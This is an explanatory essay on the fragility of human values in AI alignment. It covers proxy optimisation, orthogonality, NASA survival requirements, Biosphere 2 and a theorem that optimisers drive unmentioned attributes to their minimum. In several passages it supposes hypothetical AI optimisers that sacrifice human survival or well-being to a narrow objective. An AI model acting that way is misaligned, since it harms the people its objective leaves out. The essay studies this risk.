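# The fragility of human values: why air, food, light and heat do not guarantee an acceptable outcome under optimisation

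## What does it mean to say that human values are fragile?

The fragility of value is the thesis that if an AI, or any other process powerful enough to reshape the world toward a goal, pursues a slightly wrong version of what people care about, the resulting future will be worth little to them. The thesis belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values.

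Suppose a company orders a very capable machine to produce as much steel as it can, on condition that everyone on Earth keeps receiving air, food, light and heat. People also need drinkable water, tolerable air pressure and protection from radiation, but the order covers none of these. If using up the fresh water yields more steel, the machine has an incentive to do so and no reason to stop. People might also survive but lead lives that nobody would choose, warm and fed in lit cells, because the order leaves out freedom, company and having something to do.

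### The terms

An *optimiser* is a system that searches for and brings about the states of the world that score highest on its *objective*, the quantity to be maximised. For example, the objective of a parcel firm's dispatch program might be parcels delivered per hour. The program compares thousands of possible rounds and sends the vans out on the best one.

*True utility* is a score for how good a state is by the standards of the people concerned, counting everything they care about. Nobody has ever written down such a score. A couple might view a flat that matches every item on their list and still know that they don't want it, because they are judging it by something like true utility. Their list is a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for true utility and is usually simpler and easier to measure. An *attribute* is one feature of the world that matters to people, such as how quiet the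 street outside the flat is. An attribute that does not appear in the proxy is an *unmentioned attribute*.

A *floor* is a minimum level of some attribute that the optimiser must maintain, as when a lease obliges a landlord to keep the rooms at 18 degrees or above. In the steel case, the objective is tonnes of steel, and air, food, light and heat each have a floor. A floor differs from a *lower bound*, which is the lowest level an attribute can physically reach whatever the optimiser does. For the temperature of the rented rooms, the lower bound is near absolute zero.

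Much of this vocabulary comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which illustrates it with a system that recommends content to users. The system's designer is competent and well-meaning, and cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

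People often don't notice what their requests leave out. Intelligence Explosion's *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a popular introduction, gives the example of a man in Oxford who asks a remote assistant to find him a bicycle he can buy that day. She sends listings from all over the world. He asks for local ones and gets expensive ones, asks for cheap ones and gets children's bicycles, then asks for an adult's and gets bicycles in need of repair. Each list met the request as it then stood. Most people would have guessed the unstated requirements because they share the background knowledge needed to make sense of the request, which a proxy tends to lack.

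### Yudkowsky's thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on the risks of AI, stated the thesis in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits him with coining this use of "fragile". Yudkowsky wrote that a future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it has "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". The goal system is whatever determines what the most powerful agents of that future pursue. Metamorals are the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals.

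The claim that human values are fragile leaves room for a good future very unlike the present. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, and would count it as a success. But he argues that variety, experience and discovery come about because some agent prefers them and acts on that preference. A system that maximises paperclips (the stock example of an arbitrary goal) has no reason to produce any of them. He adds that more than one value, though not necessarily every value, is critical, meaning that losing it alone would ruin a future that kept all the others. His best-known candidate is the dislike of endless repetition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later generalised the thesis to cover any slightly wrong set of values, as well as a set with a piece missing.

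The essay states its conclusion more than it argues for it. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would require going back through 75 per cent of his earlier posts. Readers challenged him on this at once, in a comment thread that the forum LessWrong files under the title *What is human morals and metamorals?*. One objected that the central claim, that a future without human values would very probably be dull, was not properly defined, because it didn't specify how to draw the alternative goals at random or what counts as dull. Another agreed that relentless optimisation of a badly chosen objective would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single system gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over all others. The thesis does depend on that condition, which the steel case assumes, and a world of many competing systems would need a separate argument.

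The usual illustration is a telephone number. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* points out that dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to the friend they wanted. A small mistake in an instruction can cause a large loss in the result. The comparison is weak evidence that human values are fragile, however, because telephone companies assign numbers more or less arbitrarily, so nobody would expect similar numbers to reach similar people. Descriptions of what people value might have more structure.

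Cross and colleagues give a small example in which optimisation itself causes the disproportion. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The agent scores three of the four possible outcomes exactly as people do.

| Outcome | People's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
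| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The one wrong entry matters more the harder the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues describe a Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e^(k × score), where k is optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that all four outcomes start out equally likely. With no optimising power, the average score by people's standards is 0.50. At k = 1 it is 0.49, a drop too small to notice. At k = 10 the chance of a crash is about 70 per cent and the average is 0.26. At k = 50 a crash is almost certain and the average is below 0.01.

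An optimiser pursues the outcome it ranks highest, so an error does the most damage when it puts a terrible outcome at the top. If the agent had scored the crash correctly and given the second outcome 0.8 instead of 0.7, it would still have been wrong about one outcome in four, but more power would have led it to the best outcome anyway.

### Complexity and fragility

Writers often conflate the fragility of value with a related thesis, the complexity of value, which holds that what people care about cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. The LessWrong wiki states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. According to the thesis, no comparably short program captures what people want.

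Even the values behind an ordinary purchase are hard to specify. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) observes that someone buying a household product may care about its price, safety, looks, reliability, bulk and sustainability, and about supporting the seller, and that the list keeps growing as one thinks about it. Even a buyer who stopped at 24 criteria would have to decide how to score elegance, and whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times. There may also be no simple way to combine the criteria.

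The fragility of human values concerns what happens when a description of them is slightly wrong, whereas their complexity concerns how long a correct description has to be. *Complexity of value*, a GreaterWrong article that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, illustrates the difference with an imaginary specification of worthwhile happiness that takes exactly 1,000 bytes. A machine that worked from 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value, where one would naively expect 95 per cent. The figures are invented, but they make clear that fragility is a further claim, additional to complexity.

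The complexity of human values does not imply their fragility, or vice versa. A person's taste in music might take many pages to describe, but a playlist based on a description with a few mistakes could still please them very much. The need for oxygen takes one line to state, but going without it for a few minutes is fatal. If human values as a whole were complex but not fragile, a rough description would do. If they were fragile but simple, designers could write them down and check every line. The trouble that Yudkowsky predicts requires both properties, so refuting either one would seriously damage the argument.

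### Survival and value

The steel machine could fail its subjects in two ways, which rest on different claims. The survival claim, also called human fragility, is that human life depends on many physical conditions holding at once, so most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone. The value claim is that a good future depends on many goods being present together, and that a future missing some of them would be worth little even to people alive and healthy in it.

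The survival claim is based on evidence from physiology and the earth sciences, and its only evaluative premise is that people would rather not die. Both a moral sceptic and someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good can therefore accept it.

The value claim requires much more, namely that people value several things for their own sake, that these do not reduce to one another, and that plenty of one cannot make up for the absence of another. Yudkowsky supports the first two points with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including friendship, truth, freedom and adventure. A hedonist in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham would answer that people want all of these for the pleasure they bring. The LessWrong wiki concedes that it is coherent to think that only some human values matter morally, and that those might form a manageable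 set. Yudkowsky similarly concedes in the GreaterWrong article that nobody can definitively establish the complexity of value without first settling on a metaethics, an account of what moral claims are about and what would make one correct.

So an objection to one claim may not affect the other. A proof that happiness is the only thing worth having would refute the value claim, but the steel machine's subjects would still have no water. An engineer might deal with the survival claim by securing every physical condition of life and still leave everyone in the cells. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay is almost wholly about value. It warns of futures that are repetitive or have nobody in them to enjoy anything, and it hardly mentions the body's physical needs.

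### Why intelligence is not expected to fill the gap

A machine able to reorganise the world's steel industry would surely know that people drink water, but Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that this knowledge need not change what it pursues. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says it would not be surprising if an intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, had motives connected with food, air and temperature. An artificial mind need not care about such things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

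The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, and Bostrom does not infer from it that a dangerous combination is likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from it that training a very capable system does not guarantee that the system has any particular final goal, including human welfare. Orthogonality also does not show that good goals are hard to install. As Yudkowsky notes in the GreaterWrong article, builders could just write in the right goal if it were short and simple. He thinks that competence about facts spreads easily from one problem to the next because it all depends on a few principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses that fit the evidence, and that values have no such core. If so, a machine could become excellent at physics without getting any better at judging what makes a life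 go well.

Some philosophers reject the premise, at least in the form the argument for catastrophe requires. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, contend that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say a machine that escapes human control would need the general intelligence humans have, but more of it, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that being able to revise a goal is different from having a motive to. For a system that cares only about paperclips, changing its goal would nearly always be a mistake by its own standard, because it would end up with fewer paperclips. Dung's reply seems right for an optimiser as defined above, which judges only by its objective.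 Müller and Cannon may still be right that the most capable systems will not be pure optimisers, and Dung himself leaves open whether training on just any reward can produce broad competence in the real world.

Heylighen objects that today's large language models learn from text that people wrote, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. In his account, the two do not vary independently. If someone asked such a model to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, he argues, it would not propose human flesh as a raw material, even if the chemistry allowed it. But he warns that a developer who forced a language model to maximise a single strict measure would invite the fate of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food.

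## What does a human being need to stay alive?

Spacecraft engineers have to list what keeps people alive, because a cabin contains only what they put in it. People on Earth rarely need such a list, since the planet supplies most of what would be on it. The engineers' specifications are close to the instructions the steel company should have given its machine.

### What a spacecraft has to supply

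NASA keeps its requirements in the *Spaceflight Human-System Standard*. The volume on habitability, which NASA (2026) last revised in July, is 389 pages long, though much of it concerns things like hatches, alarms and seat restraints. To help people plan new missions, NASA also sorts the requirements into tiers, and it describes one tier of 60 requirements as the minimum for a human to survive.

That number is a bit misleading. About a dozen of the 60 apply only to spacesuits and spacewalks, and one covers privacy while washing. NASA's survival tier also omits light, one of the four things the steel machine must provide, although people could not grow food for long without it. Illumination is one tier up, with safety and vehicle operations.

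The table gives the main limits. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury (mmHg); normal air pressure at sea level is 760 mmHg. Most of the figures come from the habitability standard. NASA's toxicologists publish the chemical limits separately, and the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA, 2021) reported the radiation figure when NASA proposed it. The daily weights of carbon dioxide and urine come from *Needs and Effluents*, a Lunarpedia wiki page that credits NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

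| Requirement | Limit, or quantity per person | Does "air, food, light and heat" include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen pressure in the airways | Target 145–155 mmHg; 127–356 acceptable indefinitely, with monitoring at the low end | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide | At most 3 mmHg, averaged over an hour; each person breathes out 1.00 kg a day | Only if "air" means clean air |
| Total air pressure | About 260–775 mmHg | Unclear |
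| Inert gas, such as nitrogen | At least 30% of the atmosphere | Unclear |
| Chemicals in the air | Separate limits for 58 compounds | Only if "air" means clean air |
| Ordinary dust | Below 3 mg per cubic metre, and below 1 mg for the finest particles | Only if "air" means clean air |
| Temperature | 18–27 °C | The minimum, but no maximum |
| Relative humidity | 25–75% | No |
| Drinking water, including water for food | At least 2.5 litres a day | No |
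| Water for washing | At least 0.4 litres a day | No |
| Food energy | 3,035 kcal a day on average | Yes |
| Vitamins, minerals and other nutrients | American dietary reference intakes, with vitamin D at 25 micrograms a day | Unclear |
| Removal of waste | About 1.5 kg of urine a day, plus faeces | No |
| Noise | No more than the equivalent of eight hours at 75 decibels in any day | No |
| Ionising radiation | About 600 millisieverts over a career | No |

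NASA chose these limits to keep crews healthy and able to work, so they are much stricter than the limits of survival. Its absolute minimum for oxygen, 122 mmHg, is about what people in Denver breathe. Permanent residents of La Rinconada, a Peruvian mining town more than 5,000 metres up, breathe less than 80 mmHg. The survival claim concerns the wider range within which people stay alive at all, and physiologists know the limits of that range less well. NASA acknowledges that it does not know the physiological limits for too little or too much oxygen in spaceflight.

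According to Lunarpedia, a person takes in about five kilograms of oxygen, food and water a day and releases nearly all of it as carbon dioxide, sweat, water vapour in the breath, urine and faeces. Designers have to plan for people who produce more than average. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023), a brief for engineers, allows for up to seven litres of urine per person per day. An order that covers only what people take in, as the steel company's does, would leave them living in their own waste.

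### What air and heat include

A life-support system that supplied only oxygen would kill its crew, because the carbon dioxide they breathe out would build up. Suppose one person is sealed in a room of 30 cubic metres, the size of a small bedroom, and uses 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, which is Lunarpedia's average. The oxygen would take about 35 hours to fall to NASA's lower limit, but the carbon dioxide would pass 3 mmHg in under five hours. If a machine only replaced the oxygen as it was used, the person would still lose consciousness within a week, as carbon dioxide approached a tenth of the air.

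Oxygen also has to be at the right pressure. NASA calculates the pressure of the oxygen that reaches the lungs as

(P − 47) × F

where P is the total air pressure, F is the fraction of the air that is oxygen, and 47 mmHg is the pressure of the water vapour that the airways add. At sea level this comes to (760 − 47) × 0.209, or 149 mmHg. In pure oxygen, a total pressure of just 196 mmHg would give the same result. But nearly pure oxygen feeds fires, and parts of the lung collapse without enough inert gas to hold them open. NASA therefore insists on at least 30 per cent nitrogen or something similar. With F at 0.7, the total pressure has to be about 260 mmHg to deliver 149 of oxygen, and this is where the lower limit in the table comes from. The limits on oxygen, inert gas and total pressure thus depend on one another, and an engineer who changed one without looking at the others could injure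 people while meeting the specification for it.

The speed of a change matters too. NASA limits sizeable changes in cabin pressure to about 700 mmHg a minute to protect the crew's ears and lungs, even if the final pressure is safe.

Keeping each pollutant under its own limit isn't enough either. NASA divides the concentration of each compound by its limit and adds up the results, since small amounts of many substances can be toxic together. Ten compounds at a fifth of their limits give a total of 2, twice what a single compound at its limit would give. Some pollutants come from safety equipment. Halon, a fire-extinguishing gas, breaks down into highly toxic compounds if it gets hot enough. The air also has to keep moving, or the carbon dioxide people exhale collects in stagnant pockets that a sensor across the cabin might not detect.

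The list grows as people plan to visit new places. In July 2026 NASA added a limit for Martian dust of 0.1 mg per cubic metre over stays of up to 30 days. NASA calculated a limit of 0.4 mg from studies of lunar dust, then reduced it by a further factor of three because nobody has toxicity data on Martian dust.

The body can tolerate only small changes in the amount of heat it holds. NASA aims to keep crew members from storing more than 4.7 kilojoules of extra heat per kilogram of body mass or losing more than 4.1, the points at which thinking starts to suffer. Since it takes about 3.5 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of body by 1 °C, this allows a change of little more than 1 °C in either direction. People reach the upper limit sooner in humid air because sweat does not evaporate well. A steelworks could meet a minimum heat requirement and still be hot enough to kill everyone inside.

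### What food includes

NASA's figure of 3,035 kcal a day is close to the average requirement of 84 male crew members (3,041 kcal), but the average for 20 women was 2,344 kcal. The right amount of energy therefore depends on who is eating. It also depends on how hard they work, so NASA adds 200 kcal for every hour of a spacewalk.

People also have to be willing to eat what they get. NASA requires food to score at least 6 on a nine-point scale of how much people like it, throughout the mission. Apollo crews reported poor appetites because the area for body waste was about a foot from the food. Crews also drink less water when it smells or tastes bad, and become dehydrated.

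Besides energy and protein, food supplies less obvious things that people need, and doctors learned about some of them from patients who could not eat. In 1968 the American surgeons Douglas Wilmore and Stanley Dudrick published *Growth and Development of an Infant Receiving All Nutrients Exclusively by Vein*, about a baby born with almost no working bowel. She gained weight and grew on the infusions. Hospitals adopted the method, and patients began to live on it for months and then years. Some of them developed strange illnesses, which their doctors traced to substances missing from the mixture.

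American hospitals at first had no safe fat emulsion for intravenous feeding, so patients got their energy from glucose. Paulsrud and colleagues (1972) described infants on fat-free feeds who ran short of essential fatty acids, the fats that the body needs but cannot make. Adults have a large store of these in their body fat, but Wene and colleagues (1975) gave healthy men fat-free diets and found chemical signs of deficiency within two weeks. A constant flow of glucose keeps insulin high, and high insulin stops the body from releasing its stored fat, including the essential fatty acids in it.

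Adding fat solved only part of the problem, because there is more than one essential fatty acid. *A Case of Human Linolenic Acid Deficiency Involving Neurological Abnormalities* (Holman, Johnson and Hatch, 1982) describes a six-year-old girl who had lost three metres of intestine. Her doctors gave her an emulsion with ample linoleic acid but very little linolenic acid. After five months she had spells of numbness, weakness and blurred vision, and at times she could not walk. The symptoms disappeared after her doctors switched to an emulsion that contained both acids.

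The body needs trace elements in tiny amounts, and researchers identified them one by one. Karpel and Peden (1972) found copper deficiency in an infant. Kay and colleagues (1976) studied 37 adults, four of whom developed diarrhoea, depression, a rash around the mouth and hair loss, and recovered when they received zinc. The illness tended to appear once patients had begun to improve, because new tissue takes up zinc. Van Rij and colleagues (1979) treated a New Zealand patient whose muscle pain kept her from moving about normally. Selenium cleared up the pain within about a week. Abumrad and colleagues (1981) described a man who could no longer tolerate the amino acids in his feed and fell into a coma. He got better on 300 micrograms a day of a molybdenum salt.

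Impurities in early feeds had hidden some of these gaps by chance. Manufacturers made the feeds with protein broken down from milk or blood, which carried traces of metals. When they switched to purer ingredients, the metals were lost, and nobody thought to replace them because nobody had decided that patients needed them.

Scientists still disagree about whether some nutrients are essential. Jeejeebhoy and colleagues (1977) described a woman who, after three and a half years of intravenous feeding, lost weight, developed nerve damage and stopped handling glucose properly. Two weeks of added chromium restored her response to glucose. Hospitals started adding chromium to intravenous feeds, but in 2014 the European Food Safety Authority found no convincing evidence that it is an essential nutrient.

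These reports mostly describe one patient or a handful, but many of them are strong evidence because adding a single ingredient reversed a specific illness. Doctors began including the missing nutrients, and some patients have now lived on intravenous feeding for decades. So the list of nutrients seems to be finite and, for practical purposes, nearly complete. But it should worry anyone writing a specification that competent doctors who wanted their patients to live found out what they had omitted only by watching some of them fall ill over weeks or years.

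### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 was an attempt to build a substitute for a whole habitat, as intravenous feeding is a substitute for a diet. Its designers stocked a sealed glass and steel building of 1.27 hectares in Arizona with farmland, a small rainforest, a desert and an artificial ocean. Eight people went in on 26 September 1991 to live there for two years, relying on the plants to renew their oxygen.

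Instead, the oxygen fell steadily, from 20.9 per cent of the air to about 14.5 per cent after 16 months. The building stands some 1,200 metres above sea level, where air pressure is about 660 mmHg, so by NASA's formula the oxygen pressure in the crew's airways fell from 128 mmHg to 89. This is like moving to a town above 4,000 metres. The crew grew tired and slept badly, and in January 1993 the managers began pumping in oxygen.

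At first nobody could explain where the oxygen had gone. Living things that use oxygen give off a similar amount of carbon dioxide, but the carbon dioxide in the building had not risen nearly enough to match. Severinghaus and colleagues (1994), in *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2*, traced the missing gas to the concrete. The builders had used compost-rich soil, whose microbes consumed oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The microbes' carbon dioxide then reacted with calcium hydroxide in the bare concrete to form calcium carbonate. Samples of concrete from inside the building contained far more carbonate than samples from outside.

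The reaction did harm by removing carbon dioxide that the plants could have turned back into oxygen, and by preventing a buildup of carbon dioxide that would have pointed to the soil much earlier. A list of what people need would not have included the type of concrete, because it mattered only through its effect on the supply of oxygen.

Other parts of the system also failed. *Biosphere 2 and Biodiversity* (Cohen and Tilman, 1996) reported that nitrous oxide had reached 79 parts per million, high enough to interfere with vitamin B12 and so endanger the brain. All the pollinating insects had died, which left most of the plants unable to reproduce.

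Biosphere 2 was a single building and a first attempt, and better engineers with more time might well avoid its particular mistakes. It is still evidence that it is hard to know what a habitat depends on, even for designers who care about the crew. A very capable AI might know far more than those designers did. The danger then would be that it had no reason to act on what it knew, which is a separate problem. The crew could also get help from outside the building, where there was plenty of oxygen.

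### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue from this dependence that some kinds of AI would probably cause human extinction unless people took care to prevent it. Their argument concerns what they call *prepotent* AI, meaning AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that people could not stop or reverse even if everyone agreed to try. An AI could be prepotent without being cleverer than people at everything. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can kill a large animal just by copying itself too fast for the immune system to cope.

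People can live only within narrow physical limits, but engineers already build machines that work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. People need other machines to keep them alive in these places. An AI's equipment could therefore keep working after conditions had changed too much for people to survive.

A prepotent AI would, by definition, permanently change the whole Earth. Critch and Krueger allow that the early changes might be harmless, but they argue that many kinds of change, if they went on long enough, would push some physical, chemical or biological condition outside the range people can survive.

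Breaching just one of these conditions is enough to kill people, because meeting the others does not make up for it. A person with unlimited food and no oxygen dies as quickly as a person with neither. So even if each particular route to extinction is unlikely, there are many of them, and the chance that at least one occurs is much higher. Critch and Krueger conclude that most potential future states of the Earth would be unsurvivable, and that deploying a prepotent system "absent any effort to render it safe" would probably lead to one of those states.

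The comparison with machines is fair for what engineers could build, but it exaggerates how tough today's equipment is. ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose comfort standard NASA uses for its cabin limits, recommends that air entering computer servers be between 18 and 27 °C, the same range NASA sets for astronauts. Servers can run outside that range, and designers could make hardier ones if they had a reason to. The difference between humans and computers is much clearer for oxygen, drinking water and food, which computers do not need.

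### How unlikely events add up

Small risks accumulate quickly. Critch and Krueger give no figures, but suppose that survival depends on 20 conditions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of lasting through a transformation by an indifferent AI. The chance that all 20 last is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the result is about 36 per cent. The last column of the table uses 60 conditions, the number in NASA's survival tier.

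| Chance that each condition lasts | All of 20 last | All of 60 last |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% |

With 20 conditions, each would have to be about 96.6 per cent safe for people to have even a 50 per cent chance of survival. Even if each condition would probably be met, it doesn't follow that people would probably live.

The calculation is much less useful as an estimate of the actual risk, partly because the conditions are not independent. A planet that lost its atmosphere would lose its oxygen, air pressure, mild temperatures and protection from radiation all at once. When failures tend to happen together, the chance of no failure at all is higher. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI's activities never touch the biosphere, so all 20 conditions last, and a 20 per cent chance that they do, leaving each condition with a 50 per cent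 chance of lasting. Each condition still has a 90 per cent chance of lasting overall (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9), but the chance that all of them last is about 80 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if the conditions were independent.

If we know only that each of the 20 conditions has a 90 per cent chance of being met, the probability that people survive could be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if the conditions all hold or fail together, and zero if every possible future contains at least one failure. The probability depends on whether the AI's activities would affect the environment broadly or leave it mostly alone, which we can't work out from the list of bodily needs.

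The percentages are also invented. Nobody has observed an indifferent AI transforming a planet, so there is no data for estimating how often oxygen or fresh water would remain. The number of conditions is partly arbitrary too. "Breathable air" could be one condition, or several dozen if each of NASA's 58 compounds counts separately. Splitting 20 conditions into 60 while keeping 90 per cent for each would cut the calculated chance of survival from 12 per cent to 0.2 per cent, without any change in the world.

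Critch and Krueger say that an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. The most serious objection is that people would design the AI, train it on human writing, test it and reject versions that looked dangerous, rather than pick one at random. Unlike an arbitrarily generated planet, the Earth would also already suit people when the AI started work. "Most possible states of the Earth" covers a huge set of arrangements of matter, nearly all of which no AI would have any reason to produce.

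Critch and Krueger accept much of this. They say that the risk depends on the distribution from which the technology comes, which depends in turn on how much effort people put into safety. They cite two lines of research with opposing conclusions about whether a realistic amount of effort would be enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex systems with tightly linked parts should be expected to fail catastrophically sooner or later. Studies of highly reliable organisations, however, have found that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without a major incident. Critch and Krueger leave the question open, and add that building useful AI that isn't prepotent would avoid it.

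Their conclusion therefore holds most firmly for a system that nobody has tried to make safe. The steel company made a small attempt at safety, since its order clearly protects the supply of oxygen and calories and keeps people from freezing. Whether people would also have clean water, bearable heat and non-toxic air depends on how steelmaking affects each of these.

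## Why would an optimiser damage conditions it was never told about?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

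The parcel firm's dispatch program shows why the values tend to be extreme. Suppose the program, whose objective is parcels delivered per hour, also decides how long the drivers rest. Every minute of rest is a minute without deliveries, so the program cuts breaks from thirty minutes to twenty, then to ten. If cutting ten minutes helped, cutting another ten will usually help too, so the program stops only when there is nothing left to cut. Russell's "often" is accurate because some variables, such as the colour of the vans, don't affect the objective, and the program would leave them alone. If tired drivers delivered more slowly, it would allow some rest, but only as much as speeds up deliveries.

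In the longer passage reprinted by FHI, a research institute at Oxford, Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to acquire physical and computational resources, because they help with whatever task it has. People need many of the same resources.

### Ten needs and 100 units

The numbers in this example are arbitrary. Suppose the steel company's machine controls 100 units of resources (energy, materials and land), and each unit can make one unit of steel. People have ten needs. Each takes 5 units to meet, and people die if any need goes unmet. At the start, 50 units go to these needs and the other 50 go into steel. The company then orders the machine to make as much steel as it can, with minimum levels set for air, food, light and heat.

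| Use of resources | Units at the start | Units once steel is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 5 | 5 |
| Food | 5 | 5 |
| Light | 5 | 5 |
| Heat | 5 | 5 |
| Drinking water | 5 | 0 |
| Air pressure | 5 | 0 |
| Cooling | 5 | 0 |
| Removal of waste | 5 | 0 |
| Vitamins and minerals | 5 | 0 |
| Protection from radiation | 5 | 0 |
| Steel | 50 | 80 |

Everyone dies, even though the machine meets all four floors. It moves the 5 units for drinking water into steelmaking because this raises output from 50 to 55 and no floor prevents it. It does the same with the other five needs that have no floor, and stops at 80 because the floors require the remaining 20 units.

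Keeping everyone alive would have left 50 units for steel instead of 80. A pure maximiser would let people die even if the gain were a much smaller share of its output. If the machine had a million units and each need still took 5, it could make 999,950 units of steel with everyone alive or 999,980 with everyone dead. It would still choose the larger number, though the difference is 0.003 per cent, because its objective gives no weight to the deaths.

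The machine also supplies exactly 5 units each of air, food, light and heat. A landlord whose lease requires 18 degrees may let the rooms reach 20 because the tenants like it, but the machine supplies no extra heat because that would mean making less steel. Whoever sets the minimums therefore has to set them correctly. If 5 units of food is what an average person needs, many people need more and will go hungry for as long as the machine runs.

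### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome does not depend on the particular numbers. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. Higher numbers are better, so the list would include quietness rather than noise. Temperature would need two entries, one for warmth and one for coolness, because people can die of cold or heat. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

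The model represents limited resources with a function C(s), and a state s is feasible only if C(s) is zero or less. In the steel illustration, C is the number of units in use minus 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that C is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises, so every improvement uses up some resources. True utility, U, rises with each of the L attributes. The proxy depends on only J of them, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those.

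The machine moves the world through a sequence of feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest value possible in any feasible state. The model doesn't specify the sequence, so the results hold for any optimisation method that approaches this maximum.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state s*, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in s*. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound, so that s*ₖ > bₖ.

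1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε that keeps it above bₖ. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on k.
2. C rises with every attribute, so lowering k reduces it: C(s* − εeₖ) < C(s*) ≤ 0, where eₖ stands for one unit of attribute k. This frees some resources.
3. C is continuous, so the machine can use the freed resources to raise some attribute j that the proxy does include. For some small δ above zero, C(s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ) ≤ 0, and the new state is feasible.
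4. The proxy rises with j, so the new state has a higher proxy score than s*.

But a final state must have the highest proxy score of any feasible state, so s* cannot be final. The machine can keep making such exchanges until every unmentioned attribute reaches its lower bound.

The theorem explains both results in the steel illustration. The objective is steel alone, and the order prevents air, food, light and heat from falling below 5 units. In the proof, that floor acts as the lower bound for those four needs, while the other six have a lower bound of zero. So the machine ends with exactly 5 units for each of the first four and zero for each of the other six.

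The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) observes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof requires the proxy to rise with each attribute it includes, but does not require this of true utility. Theorem 1 therefore still applies to the survival claim, even though people's chances of living don't rise smoothly with every extra litre of water. Below a certain amount they die, and above it more water makes little difference.

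The argument also applies if people use the proxy only because it has usually gone along with something they value. Neth gives the example of a university department that measures its research success by counting publications. At first, more publications may well mean more good research. But time is limited, and if the department keeps maximising the count, its staff will stop spending time on originality and significance, and will send journals variations of the same paper. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines optimise it. Neth suggests that Theorem 1 helps to explain the law. A high count used to go with good work partly because researchers also put effort into things that nobody counted, and maximising the count takes that effort away.

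Theorem 1 does not show that the final state is bad. Suppose that people care about two attributes, x and y, that true utility is x + 2y, and that the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5. A machine that maximises y alone will drive x to zero, but this also maximises true utility, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same amount of resources. The theorem also does not show how quickly the unmentioned attributes fall.

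### When the losses outweigh the gains

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use their content recommendation system to show how optimisation can help at first and then do harm. Its proxy includes revenue and engagement but leaves out diversity and well-being. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to no more than 100.

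Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the optimisation from a starting point with high diversity and well-being. True utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting level. This happened whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 2, diversity and well-being each start at 6, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
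|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Final state | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

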